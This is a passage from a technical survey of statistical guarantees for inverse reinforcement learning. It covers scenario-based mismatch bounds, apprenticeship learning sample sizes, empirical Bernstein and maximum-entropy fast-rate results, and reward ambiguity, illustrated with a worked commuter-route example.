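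They also construct one fixed problem that is hard at every sample size, though only for a restricted class of estimators. The context is a random direction s in d dimensions, the option is a number a between −1 and 1, and the score is −2|a| + a + a(s·w) with unknown weights w. The true w is zero, so the expert always chooses a = 0, and each demonstration reveals only that −3 ≤ s·w ≤ 1. Estimators in the class minimise a strictly monotone function of a linear function of the weights. Their solution is a corner of the set of consistent weights, where the constraints from exactly d demonstrations hold with equality. The problem is then fully supported, and the mismatch exceeds ε with exactly the probability in the coin-toss formula. With d = 10 and n = 500, it exceeds 0.031 for 5% of logs, so no proof can lower the limit for this class without further assumptions.

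The restriction is strong. In this problem, a learner who returns the shortest w gets w = 0 from every log and never errs. Fatemi and colleagues have to exclude some objectives, because for any fixed problem there is a J whose minimum is at the true weights. But their class also excludes squared length, the objective they use in their own experiments. The only lower bound for that objective is the general one, whose constant is unspecified.

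Fatemi and colleagues ran experiments with simulated experts who never erred, using 15 options per context and d = 5, 10 or 20. A random matrix in each context turned 15 fixed vectors into features. They trained on up to 300 demonstrations and counted mismatches on 1,000 new contexts, averaging over ten runs. The mismatch fell roughly as 1/n and was larger for larger d, as predicted. With δ = 0.1 and n = 300, the simple formula gives 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15 for d = 5, 10 and 20.

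The incenter estimator had the lowest mismatch for all three values of d, which Fatemi and colleagues attribute to fewer ties. That explanation is doubtful here because the matrix entries vary continuously, so an exact tie in a new context has probability zero. A more likely explanation is that weights near the middle of the cone are closer to the true weights than those on its boundary.

A method that needs less computation did about as well as the shortest consistent weights. At each step, it finds the comparison that the current weights violate most and changes the weights just enough to satisfy it. It takes as many steps as there are demonstrations. The resulting weights may not be consistent with the whole log, so the theorem does not cover them.

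### Total regret when contexts are random or adversarial

Suppose the learner recommends a route on every trip, sees the driver's choice afterwards, and refits the weights. Its cumulative regret is the total true reward lost over T trips. With the incenter estimator and independent trips, the average mismatch on trip t is at most d/t, and each mismatch loses at most ‖θ₀‖B of true reward. Fatemi and colleagues sum these bounds over the trips and find that the expected regret is at most ‖θ₀‖B·d(1 + ln(T/d)). Over 500 trips, the learner loses on average at most as much as it would from 49 worst-case mistakes.

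Besbes and colleagues study the same protocol without any distribution over contexts, so an adversary may choose each context after seeing the learner's method. For a single decision, the best policy treats the circumcenter, the axis of the narrowest round cone containing all consistent weights, as the true weights. If the learner repeats this policy on every trip, the adversary can choose contexts that cause a substantial loss each time but reveal almost nothing new about the weights, so the total loss grows in proportion to T.

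They replace the cone of consistent weights with a slightly larger ellipsoidal one. A context that causes a large loss then also shrinks the cone considerably, so the adversary cannot inflict large losses without revealing information about the weights. The algorithm skips the update when its recommendation was nearly optimal, which keeps the cone from becoming too thin. The total regret is of order d⁴ ln T. For the driver, d⁴ ln T is about 62,000 before constants, while the regret over 500 trips can be at most 500 in the theorem's units. Gollapudi et al. (2021) and Sakaue et al. (2025) reduced the order to d ln T with other algorithms.

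With random contexts, the simpler method of plain refitting therefore works, but the rate is nearly the same as in the adversarial case. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the rate cannot be much better, again only for learners in their restricted class, whose expected total loss on the fixed hard problem is at least d ln((T + 1)/(d + 1)). The general lower bound does not imply this result, because its hard case may change with n, so the losses on different trips cannot be added up.

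### Counting the support constraints afterwards

A solution may depend on far fewer than d demonstrations. In *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, Campi and Garatti (2016) let the learner solve the problem, count the k support constraints, and then state a limit ε(k). The learner counts them by removing each demonstration whose constraint holds with equality and checking whether the solution changes.

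Simply putting k in place of d in the coin-toss formula would be wrong. The formula for k unknowns applies when the number of support constraints is k for every log, whereas here k varies with the log, and a small k may itself be luck. The valid limit ε(k) is the value of ε that solves

(k + 1)·P(X = k + 1) = δ·P(X ≥ k + 1),

where X is the number of heads in n + 1 tosses of a coin with probability ε of heads. Suppose the driver's reward rests on four of the 500 trips. With δ = 0.05, ε(4) is 0.025, compared with 0.031 from the count of features. The invalid substitution would have given 0.015.

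The advantage disappears at six support trips, where both limits are about 0.031. With ten, the wait-and-judge limit is worse, at 0.043. No method could improve on the older bound for every k, because that bound is exact for fully supported problems. Computing both limits at δ = 0.05 and reporting the smaller one could raise the probability of failure to 0.10.

The gain is much larger when there are many features. With products of up to three features, the driver has d = 285, and the older bound on the mismatch is about 0.6. If the solution depends on 15 trips, the wait-and-judge bound is 0.057. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a survey, recommends the wait-and-judge theorem for this kind of problem, where the number of support constraints is hard to bound in advance or there are too few data for the older bound.

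In their own example, Campi and Garatti found the smallest sphere around 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions. The problem had 101 unknowns and 28 support constraints. At δ = 10⁻⁶, their bound limited the probability that a new point falls outside the sphere to 6.71%, compared with 15.17% from the older bound. The true probability was 3.67%. If they had known in advance that the problem would always have 28 support constraints, the limit would have been 5.97%. They call the effect of not knowing k in advance minor. It is minor at such a small δ, but at the driver's δ of 0.05 it raises the limit from 0.015 to 0.025.

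Unlike the older bound, the theorem requires that the support constraints alone reproduce the solution, and repeated trips can break this condition. If two identical commutes constrain the weights, deleting either one leaves the solution unchanged, so neither counts as a support constraint. A log made up of such pairs could have k = 0 even though its trips determine the reward.

### Logs that are consistent by luck

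All these mismatch bounds assume that some reward in the class explains every demonstration, including those not yet recorded. One clear mistake in a demonstration can leave the scenario problem without a solution, so bounds for drivers who make mistakes need a loss that allows an imperfect fit.

Finding consistent weights for one log does not always confirm the assumption, as the driver who tosses a coin on every trip shows. Thomas Cover published a count in 1965 that applies when the feature differences are in general position. By this count, weights on ten features will almost never fit 500 such trips. With 285 features, some weights will fit the log with probability 99.9%, although no weights predict the driver's next toss. The older bound then limits the mismatch to about 0.6, which is compatible with the true value of 1/2 but shows that a perfect fit means little with so many features.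 With ten features, a perfect fit is evidence of regularity, but it does not prove that the driver never errs. A driver who errs on 1% of trips has a 0.7% chance of completing 500 without a mistake.

### Sampled constraints in continuous problems

Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, use the scenario theorem for a different purpose. They infer a cost function c when states and actions are continuous, as in robotics. The learner writes c and a value function u, which stands for the lowest expected total cost from each state, as weighted sums of chosen basis functions. For every state x and action a, it requires

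c(x, a) + γ·(average of u at the next state) − u(x) ≥ −ε,

so no action can undercut u by more than ε. The discounted total of the left-hand side along the demonstrator's own behaviour must also be at most ε. Together, these conditions make the demonstrator's policy optimal under c to within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ), which is 21ε for γ = 0.95. A further condition, that the left-hand side integrates to one over all states and actions, excludes constant costs.

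The learner minimises ε, so the cost need not fit perfectly, and a large minimum indicates that the basis is too poor. Because there are infinitely many inequalities, Kamoutsi and colleagues draw N state-action pairs at random and enforce only the inequalities for those. The scenario theorem bounds the probability that a random pair violates its inequality. This bound alone is not enough, because an optimal policy could visit exactly the few pairs where the inequality fails.

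If the left-hand side changes by at most L per unit of distance, an inequality that fails by more than ε at one pair also fails throughout a ball of radius ε/L around it. So if the violation probability is below the smallest probability of any such ball, no inequality can fail by more than ε anywhere. But the probability of a ball shrinks exponentially with the number of state and action coordinates. For example, suppose a ball of radius r has probability r² with two coordinates and r⁶ with six. With 20 basis functions, ε itself as the 21st unknown, ε/L = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the simple formula requires about 4,800 pairs in the first case and 48 million in the second. The method of Dexter and colleagues for continuous states scales exponentially in a similar way.

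The learner generates these pairs itself rather than taking them from demonstrations, and it needs the transition probabilities or a simulator to evaluate each inequality. The demonstrator's behaviour appears only in the condition on its discounted total. If the demonstrator's policy is unknown, the learner has to estimate this total from recorded trajectories, which adds a separate error term. Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest drawing the pairs from the regions that the demonstrator visits, which might scale better, but they leave this to future work.

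## How averages, variances and curvature of the sample enter the bounds

When Kamoutsi and colleagues do not know the demonstrator's policy, they estimate its discounted total cost by averaging over recorded trajectories. For linear rewards, a learning method often uses only such averages from the demonstrations. Since a policy's value is θ times its feature expectations, a method that only compares policies by value can replace the driver's 500 trips with ten numbers, the mean total of each feature. Its statistical error depends on how far these ten means are from their true values, and the learner can bound that distance without considering every reward in the class.

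### Matching the demonstrator's mean features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator, without requiring that the learner recover the demonstrator's weights. They scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 at each step and assume that the absolute values of the true weights θ₀ sum to at most 1. Let f be the demonstrator's feature expectations and f(π) those of a policy π. Then

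|θ₀·f(π) − θ₀·f| ≤ ‖θ₀‖ ‖f(π) − f‖ ≤ ‖f(π) − f‖,

so a policy whose feature expectations come within ε of the demonstrator's loses at most ε, whatever the true weights are.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the reward weights that maximise the margin by which the demonstrator's expected reward exceeds that of every policy found so far, as in a support vector machine. It then computes the best policy under those weights, adds it to the set, and repeats until the margin falls below a tolerance. A random mixture of the policies in the set then nearly matches the demonstrator's feature expectations.

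The learner doesn't know f and uses the average f̂ over n recorded trajectories instead. Multiplying by 1 − γ brings the discounted total of each feature between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The scaled mean of one feature is off by more than τ, in either direction, with probability at most 2·exp(−2nτ²). By the union bound, at least one of the d means is off by more than τ with probability at most 2d·exp(−2nτ²). If every entry of f̂ is within ε/(2√d) of the truth, the distance ‖f̂ − f‖ is at most ε/2, which leaves the other ε/2 for the algorithm's tolerance. Setting τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√d) and the failure probability to δ gives

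n ≥ (2d/(ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2d/δ),

and this is the formula in the paper.

For d = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1.2 million trajectories. The target is strict, because the values of two policies can differ by up to 10 with this discount, so an error of 0.1 is 1% of the range. An error of 1 would require 12,000 trajectories. With the driver's 500 trips, the formula guarantees an error of at most 4.9, about half the range.

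Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer demonstrations in practice. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the formula would require 10 million trajectories for an error of 1% of the range, but the learned policies came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few. In a driving simulation, they estimated the features for each of five driving styles from a single two-minute drive of 1,200 steps, and the learned policies imitated every style recognisably. The match was sometimes rough. For example, a demonstrator who tried to hit other cars spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the policy learned from that drive spent 32% there. The theorem gives no guarantee for these driving policies, because each was learned from only one trajectory (n = 1).

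The bound is loose partly because it has to hold for every reward in the class and every distribution of the features. A Bayesian alternative covers only the rewards that remain plausible given the demonstrations.

### From d to the logarithm of d

The factor d in the formula comes from measuring distance by ‖f̂ − f‖, which adds up the errors of all features. Since the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the loss in value can't exceed the largest gap in any one feature:

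|θ₀·f(π) − θ₀·f| ≤ max over i of |fᵢ(π) − fᵢ|.

Suppose each entry of f̂ is within ε/2 of the true f, and the learner picks the policy that minimises the largest gap to f̂. The demonstrator's policy has a gap of at most ε/2, so the chosen policy does too, and its gap to the true f is at most ε. The factor √d disappears from τ, and the number of features d now enters only through the union bound, as a logarithm. The required number of trajectories falls to (2/(ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2d/δ), or about 120,000 in the example.

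Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, obtained a logarithmic dependence by treating the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy to maximise its advantage over the demonstrator, and an opponent chooses weights to minimise that advantage. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so the learner has to know in advance whether each feature is desirable. In each round, the algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does badly compared with the demonstrator. The final policy is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds.

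Their features lie between −1 and 1, and their theorem requires

n ≥ (2/(ε′(1 − γ))²) · ln(2d/δ), with ε′ = ε/3,

if the learner solves each planning problem exactly and the true reward is linear in the features. Here the bracket (2/(ε′(1 − γ))²) means 2 divided by the square of ε′(1 − γ), as in Abbeel and Ng's formula. The division by three is necessary because the estimate f̂ enters the comparison twice and the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds.

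For the same example, the result is 1.08 million trajectories, only 10% less than Abbeel and Ng's number. Even this reduction depends on knowing the signs of the weights. To allow both signs, the learner adds a negative copy of each feature and one feature that is always zero, which makes 21 features and requires 1.21 million trajectories. With 285 features whose weights have known signs, the result is 1.7 million trajectories instead of 53 million.

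Syed and Schapire believe that the smaller sample size also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The main advantages of their own algorithm are that it needs fewer rounds and that its guarantee limits only how much worse the policy can be than the demonstrator's. The learner may outperform the demonstrator if another policy does better on every feature. The number of rounds grows like ln d instead of d ln d, but the theorem still requires about 930,000 rounds in the example, and each round involves solving a planning problem.

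### What a small variance saves

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a feature, so it gives the same error bound for a toll the driver pays on half of all trips as for one the driver never pays. The variance distinguishes these cases. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and many features have a much smaller variance.

An older inequality by Bernstein exploits a small variance, but the learner has to know the variance in advance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, gave improved constants for a version that uses the variance of the sample. For n independent values between 0 and 1 with sample variance V, it gives with probability at least 1 − δ

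true mean ≤ sample mean + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The second term on the right shrinks like 1/√n but is small when V is small. The last term covers the possibility that the sample variance is itself too low by luck, and it shrinks like 1/n. With δ = 0.05, the sum of these two terms compares with Hoeffding's limit as follows:

| Sample variance V | n = 500 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
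| 0.25 | 0.078 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.0014 |
| 0 | 0.017 | 0.0002 |
| Hoeffding, for any variance | 0.055 | 0.0055 |

At 500 trips, the new limit is tighter than Hoeffding's only if the variance V is below about 0.095. When V is 0.01, the new limit is about half of Hoeffding's at 500 trips and about a quarter at 50,000.

If each scaled feature of the apprenticeship problem has a sample variance of 0.01, the number of trajectories required falls from 120,000, the figure from the largest-gap argument, to about 10,700. The learner cannot plan on this reduction, because the sample variance is known only after the data are collected. A learner who checks the bound repeatedly during collection also has to divide δ among the checks.

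The variance helps less when the held-out test is small. With five errors in 100 trips, the empirical Bernstein limit on the mismatch is 0.20, compared with 0.17 from Hoeffding's inequality and about 0.10 from the exact binomial method. The last term of the empirical Bernstein inequality contributes 0.09 of the 0.20. This inequality is more useful for graded losses such as the suboptimality loss, for which no exact binomial calculation exists.

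Variance also affects which reward a learner should choose. Suppose one reward has a loss of 0.30 on every trip, while another has a loss of 0 on some trips and 1 on others, with a true average of 0.32. In about 16% of 500-trip logs, the second reward has the lower empirical loss, so a learner that minimises empirical loss picks it. Sample variance penalisation minimises the empirical loss plus a multiple of √(V/n). With the multiplier from the inequality above, the learner would pick the second reward in fewer than one log in a thousand.

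Maurer and Pontil extend the inequality to whole classes of functions and show that in some situations this method's excess loss is of order 1/n, while that of plain minimisation is of order 1/√n. The excess loss is the expected loss minus the lowest expected loss in the class. A consistent reward has zero loss on every recorded trip, so the sample variance of its loss is also zero. The 1/√n term then vanishes, leaving a bound of order 1/n, the same rate that the scenario approach gives for mismatch.

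### Maximum entropy and a convex loss

A reward that is consistent with every demonstration leaves no variance in the loss, which explains rates of order 1/n. When the demonstrator sometimes chooses lower-scoring options, the curvature of the loss can explain these rates instead.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator maximises the policy's value plus T times its entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable the actions are, and equals the average of −ln of each chosen action's probability, summed over the steps. The temperature T sets how much randomness the demonstrator accepts. For a single choice among routes, the policy that maximises this objective is Boltzmann-rational. People's errors may not follow this pattern.

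Let J(θ) be the highest sum of value and T times entropy that any policy achieves under θ, and let φ̄ be the mean features of the demonstrations. The learner minimises

J(θ) − θ·φ̄.

For a single choice, J(θ) = T ln Σ exp(θ·φ(y)/T), a smoothed maximum of the scores. At T = 0, J becomes the ordinary maximum and the loss becomes the average suboptimality loss. The loss is convex because J is the maximum of a set of functions, one per policy, that are affine in θ.

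The gradient of the loss is the mean features under the model minus φ̄. If the minimum isn't on the boundary of the allowed weights, the model therefore reproduces the demonstrator's mean features exactly, a condition that Abbeel and Ng approximate. Entropy gives every θ a unique best policy. It also makes the optimal weights unique, except in directions that don't affect behaviour.

The second derivative of the loss, a d × d matrix C, describes its curvature. For a single choice, C is the covariance matrix of the features under the model, divided by T. The curvature is high in directions where a small change in the weights noticeably changes the choices. If a feature is the same for all routes, the loss has no curvature in the direction of that feature's weight.

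### From errors in the means to errors in the weights

Suppose every trip offers two routes that differ by 1 in a single feature, and T = 1. If the driver takes one of them with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). After 500 trips, the observed share of that route has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500), and dividing by the curvature gives the approximate error in the weight:

| p | Standard error of the share | Curvature | Error in the weight | Curvature × squared error |
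|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.0045 | 0.0099 | 0.45 | 0.002 |

The weight is much less certain in the second case, because a driver who nearly always takes the same route reveals little about the strength of the preference. However, a given error in the weight also changes the predictions less in that case. The last column, which multiplies the squared error by the curvature, is 1/500 in both cases.

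Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for sequential problems with d features. Let θ⋆ be the weights that minimise the expected loss, θ̂ the learned weights, e = θ̂ − θ⋆ the error in the weights, and g the error in the mean features. The empirical loss of any θ differs from its expected loss only by θ·g, because J does not depend on the demonstrations. Since θ̂ has the lowest empirical loss,

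expected loss of θ̂ − expected loss of θ⋆ ≤ e·g.

If the learner knows only that weights have length at most R, then e can be as long as 2R, and the right-hand side shrinks like g, at the rate 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that earlier results on excess loss have this slower rate, including their own 2023 result in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Curvature improves the rate because a loss that rises steeply away from its minimum also limits the size of e. To a first approximation, e = C⁻¹g, with C taken at θ⋆, so e and g both shrink like 1/√n and their product shrinks like 1/n.

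Under the same approximation, the curvature-weighted squared error e·Ce equals g·C⁻¹g. Let V now be the covariance matrix of the feature totals of one demonstration. The mean over n demonstrations has covariance V/n, so the average of g·C⁻¹g is

tr(VC⁻¹)/n = d⋆/n,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The number d⋆ = tr(VC⁻¹) is the effective dimension. It is large if the features vary strongly from one demonstration to the next in directions where the loss is flat. If the model is well-specified and nothing but the demonstrator's choices is random, then V = TC and d⋆ = Td. At T = 1, the effective dimension is therefore just the number of features.

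### The fast-rate theorem

The formula e = C⁻¹g is only approximate because the curvature changes with θ. The main technical step of the proof limits this change. For a single choice whose longest feature vector has length b, moving the weights by a distance r multiplies the curvature in any direction by a factor between exp(−2br/T) and exp(2br/T). This property is called pseudo-self-concordance.

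With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem then gives

e·Ce ≤ k²u, where u = 4d⋆ ln(2/δ)/n + 32b² ln²(2/δ)/(λn²),

where λ is the lowest curvature in any direction at θ⋆. The factor k equals s/(1 − exp(−s)) with s = 4bR/T, and it allows for the change in curvature between θ⋆ and θ̂.

A second bound covers predictions. The KL divergence of a model from the demonstrator is the average, over the demonstrator's trajectories, of the logarithm of how much more probable they are under the demonstrator's policy than under the model. It is zero only if the two agree. The excess expected loss is T times the excess KL divergence, so

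KL of the learned model ≤ KL of the best model in the class + (k/T)u.

The first term on the right is zero in the well-specified case, but in the misspecified case more data does not reduce it. Apart from this term, both bounds shrink like d⋆/n.

For longer trajectories with deterministic outcomes, the same constants apply if b bounds the feature totals from any step to the end. If outcomes are random, the general proof multiplies s by the horizon H. With 40 steps and R = b = T = 1, this raises k from about 4 to 160.

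The paper's main theorem replaces k by a fixed constant below 1.6, but only once n is large enough to confine θ̂ to a region around θ⋆ in which the curvature changes by at most a factor of about e ≈ 2.718. With certain outcomes, this requires n to be at least of order

(b²/(Tλ)) · max(d⋆/T, 1) · ln(1/δ).

In a favourable example with ten features, each trip has 20 possible routes, and each route moves one feature up or down by 1 from a common average of zero. The driver has no preferences and picks at random, and T = R = 1. Then b = 1, d⋆ = 10 and λ = 0.1, the largest λ possible for these values of b, d and T. After 500 trips, classical asymptotic theory predicts a curvature-weighted squared error of about d⋆/n = 0.02 and a KL divergence of about half that.

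The guaranteed limits at δ = 0.05 are 5.2 and 1.3. The limit on the weights is uninformative, because the weighted squared error between two weight vectors of length at most 1 cannot exceed 0.4 here. This limit falls below 0.4 only at about 6,200 trips. The version with the fixed constant requires about 30,000 trips, where it limits the error to 0.012, far above the predicted 0.0003. Like Abbeel and Ng's bound, the theorem describes how the error shrinks much more accurately than it describes the error's size.

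Lower temperatures increase the minimum sample size. In the example with two routes and one feature, suppose the true weight is 1. At T = 1, the driver takes the lower-scoring route on 27% of trips, and the minimum sample size is about 380. At T = 0.1, the driver takes that route once in 22,000 trips, and the minimum is about 1.6 million. The loss becomes almost flat because larger weights would predict the choices equally well. This theorem requires a driver who errs often enough to reveal the size of the weights, whereas the scenario approach covers a driver who never errs.

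### Can a learner do better than d/n?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound, which holds in any small region around any weights θ₀ with positive curvature. For large enough n, every learning method has a curvature-weighted squared error of at least cTd/n with probability at least 1/2 for some true weights in that region. So even a learner who already knows the weights approximately cannot improve the rate.

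The proof uses Fano's inequality in the same way as Komanduru and Honorio's lower bound for transitions, here with a family of at least 8ᵈ weight vectors inside the region.

In the well-specified case with no randomness outside the demonstrator's choices, d⋆ = Td, so the upper and lower bounds depend on T, d and n in the same way. The proof of the lower bound gives c = 0.00014, while the upper bound with the fixed constant has a factor of about 37 at δ = 0.05. The classical prediction has a factor of 1. The lower bound therefore rules out a faster rate but still allows much better constants.

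### When luck enters the record

The feature totals of a trajectory depend on the demonstrator's choices and on luck, and only the choices carry information about the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the covariance V into an action part and a dynamics part. In the well-specified case the action part is exactly TC, so

d⋆ = Td + tr(V_dyn C⁻¹),

where V_dyn is the covariance due to random starting states and random outcomes of actions. The lower bound still contains only Td. Random dynamics therefore open a gap between the bounds, which can be large even when roads behave predictably.

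Suppose again that each trip offers two routes, now differing by one kilometre, and that the driver is indifferent between them. Differences in destination give trip lengths a standard deviation of 5 km. At T = 1, the curvature is 0.25 and the variance of the recorded distance is 25.25, so the effective dimension is 101 instead of 1. The method needs about a hundred times as many trips because it compares the average distance in the log with the average over all trips the driver might make. If the log happens to contain unusually many long trips, the driver appears to prefer longer routes.

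For this driver, the learner can fix the problem by computing J from the logged destinations instead of the full distribution of destinations, so that both averages refer to the same trips. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the loss then equals T times the average negative log-likelihood and remains convex. The likelihood measures how probable each choice is given the situation in which the driver made it, so a run of long trips does not affect it.

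If the outcomes of actions are also random, the likelihood has effective dimension d, the best possible value in the well-specified case, but its loss may no longer be convex. Each recorded transition adds to the loss the value of the state that followed and subtracts the average value over the states that might have followed. These terms cancel when the outcome is certain. Otherwise, the subtracted term can give the loss negative curvature.

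Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps, two states, two actions and a single trajectory. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at the weights (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2). At their midpoint, (−1, 3), it is 1.64, higher than at either point, so a method that only takes steps that lower it may not reach the best weights. It is an open question whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally feasible under random dynamics, even with few states and actions.

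Another bound for the likelihood method does not depend on curvature and holds at every sample size. It limits the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 2. In the example with 20 routes, this limit is 0.53 after 500 trips, whereas the KL bound implies a limit of 1.3. The bound assumes that the learner finds the global minimum. In the misspecified case, it also depends on the largest ratio of the demonstrator's probabilities to the best model's, which can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite.

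### What the learner can compute

Some of these bounds can be evaluated from the log and the feature map, while others contain quantities that depend on the unknown demonstrator:

| Quantity | Used by | Available to the learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean features of the log | all methods based on feature expectations | yes |
| Number and range of features, discount | Abbeel and Ng; Syed and Schapire | yes |
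| Sample variance | Maurer and Pontil | yes |
| Curvature at the learned weights | estimates of d⋆ and λ | yes, with a model of the environment |
| Effective dimension d⋆ and lowest curvature λ at θ⋆ | Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | no |
| KL divergence of the best model in the class | Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | no |

The natural estimate of d⋆ uses the covariance of the recorded features and the curvature at θ̂. With enough data it should be close to d⋆, but substituting it into the theorem gives an estimate of the bound rather than a guarantee. The error can be large when λ is small, because dividing by a small curvature magnifies any error in estimating that curvature.

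A learner can use pseudo-self-concordance to obtain a guaranteed upper bound on d⋆. Both θ̂ and θ⋆ have length at most R, so the curvature at θ⋆ is at least exp(−4bR/T) times the curvature at θ̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that d⋆ is at most b²/λ. In the example with 20 routes, using the curvature at θ̂ to bound the curvature at θ⋆ loosens the bound on d⋆ by a factor of 55. If the lowest curvature at θ̂ is 0.1, the learner can certify only that d⋆ is at most about 550, although its true value is 10.

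Even this calculation requires the transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states, because J depends on them. These may be easy to obtain for a road map, but for a robot in contact with its surroundings the learner would have to estimate them, and the theorem has no term for the estimation error.

The guarantees of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire do not require curvature, but they depend on how well the features represent the true reward. In Syed and Schapire's theorem, a reward that deviates from the best linear one by up to 0.01 per step contributes 0.2 to the error bound at γ = 0.9, so no number of demonstrations can guarantee the target of ε = 0.1. The size of the deviation cannot be determined from the log.

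## From predicting demonstrations to performing well under the true reward

The guarantees on expected loss and mismatch apply to new demonstrations from the same source as the recorded ones. If the environment changes, two rewards that fit every possible demonstration equally well can favour opposite actions.

### Two explanations for one log

Suppose the driver's city has a single toll, $4 on the bridge. Under reward A, every minute subtracts 1 from a route's score and every dollar of toll subtracts 3. Under reward B, every minute subtracts 1, every bridge crossing subtracts 12, and tolls don't matter. Both rewards subtract 12 for a bridge crossing, so they give every route in the city the same score. They have the same loss on any log from this city, so no number of demonstrations there can distinguish them.

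The city then moves the toll from the bridge to the tunnel. For a trip that takes 20 minutes by either way, the scores are:

| Reward | Bridge, before | Tunnel, before | Bridge, after | Tunnel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dislikes tolls) | −32 | −20 | −20 | −32 |
| B (dislikes the bridge) | −32 | −20 | −32 | −20 |

Before the change, both rewards favour the tunnel. Afterwards, A favours the bridge and B still favours the tunnel. If A is the true reward and the learner has inferred B, the regret is 12 on every such trip.

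Sequential problems are ambiguous even if no two features coincide. Suppose a left turn at a junction leads to the depot and a right turn leads to a car park. One reward function gives 1 for being at the depot, and another gives 1 for turning left. Turning left is optimal under both. If a new one-way system swaps the two destinations, turning right becomes optimal under the first, while turning left remains optimal under the second.

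These two rewards differ by potential shaping. Take any function η of the state, and add to the reward of each action

η(s) − γ·(average of η at the next state).

Along a trajectory these terms cancel on average, except for η at the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot affect. Every policy's value from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Without discounting, setting η to −1 at the depot and 0 elsewhere turns the depot reward into the left-turn reward. The cancellation depends on the transition probabilities used to compute the averages, so it fails when they change.

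### The feasible reward set

Instead of picking one reward, a learner can estimate all of them. The feasible reward set contains every reward, with values between −1 and 1, that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for it from earlier work. With a finite horizon H and no discounting, a reward makes the demonstrator optimal exactly when it has the form

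r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − (average of V_{h+1} at the next state) − G_h(s, a)

at every step h. V can be any function of the state and the step that is zero after the last step. G is zero for actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes and non-negative for all others.

The formula works because V is the demonstrator's value and G is the value lost by deviating once. Taking action a and then following the demonstrator gives an expected return of r_h(s, a) plus the average of V_{h+1}. This total equals V_h(s) − G_h(s, a), which is never more than V_h(s) and equals V_h(s) for the demonstrator's own actions.

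For a demonstrator who takes one action in each state, V and G together contain SAH free numbers, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The reward has the same number of entries, so optimal behaviour rules out rewards only by requiring G to be non-negative. Setting V and G to zero gives the zero reward.

The learner needs to know the transition probabilities and which actions the demonstrator takes in each state. How often the demonstrator takes each action doesn't matter under this model, because an optimal demonstrator takes only optimal actions.

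### What estimating the set costs

Metelli and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards by their largest difference at any state, action and step. They measure the error of an estimated set of rewards by its Hausdorff distance from the true set. This is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other.

They let the learner query any state, action and step. Each query returns one random next state and one action by the demonstrator. To keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, every method needs an average of at least

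(1/1024) · (H³SA/ε²) · (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

queries on some problem, even if it knows the demonstrator's policy. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³ and the constant is 1/512.

The ln(1/δ) term comes from problems in which one of the A actions is slightly more likely than the others to reach a particular state. The learner has to find that action to know which rewards make the demonstrator's choice optimal. The S term comes from problems in which each action can lead to many states with slightly different probabilities. For a single reward, the learner needs only the average of one function V over the next states, but for the whole set of rewards it needs this average for every V, so it has to estimate all the probabilities. Earlier analyses compared each set with a single reference reward and so did not require these estimates.

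A simple algorithm achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors. It samples every combination of state, action and step equally often and stops when its error bars are below ε. But the constants differ greatly. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the lower bound is 6.8 million queries, and the published formula for the algorithm gives about 3 trillion.

The result also depends on allowing arbitrary rewards. Suppose action 1 leads to state X with probability 0.51 and to state Y otherwise, action 2 leads to each with probability 0.5, and the demonstrator takes action 1. If rewards may depend only on the state, X must score at least as high as Y. A learner who estimates 0.49 instead of 0.51 concludes the opposite. Metelli and colleagues show in a similar example that the distance between the two sets is at least 1, no matter how small the estimation error. If rewards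 may depend on the action, a small bonus for action 1 removes the problem.

Many methods, including those of Abbeel and Ng and of Komanduru and Honorio, use rewards that depend only on the state. Requiring the same reward function at every step causes similar jumps. Requiring a fixed margin can leave the estimated set empty.

### When a small error bounds regret

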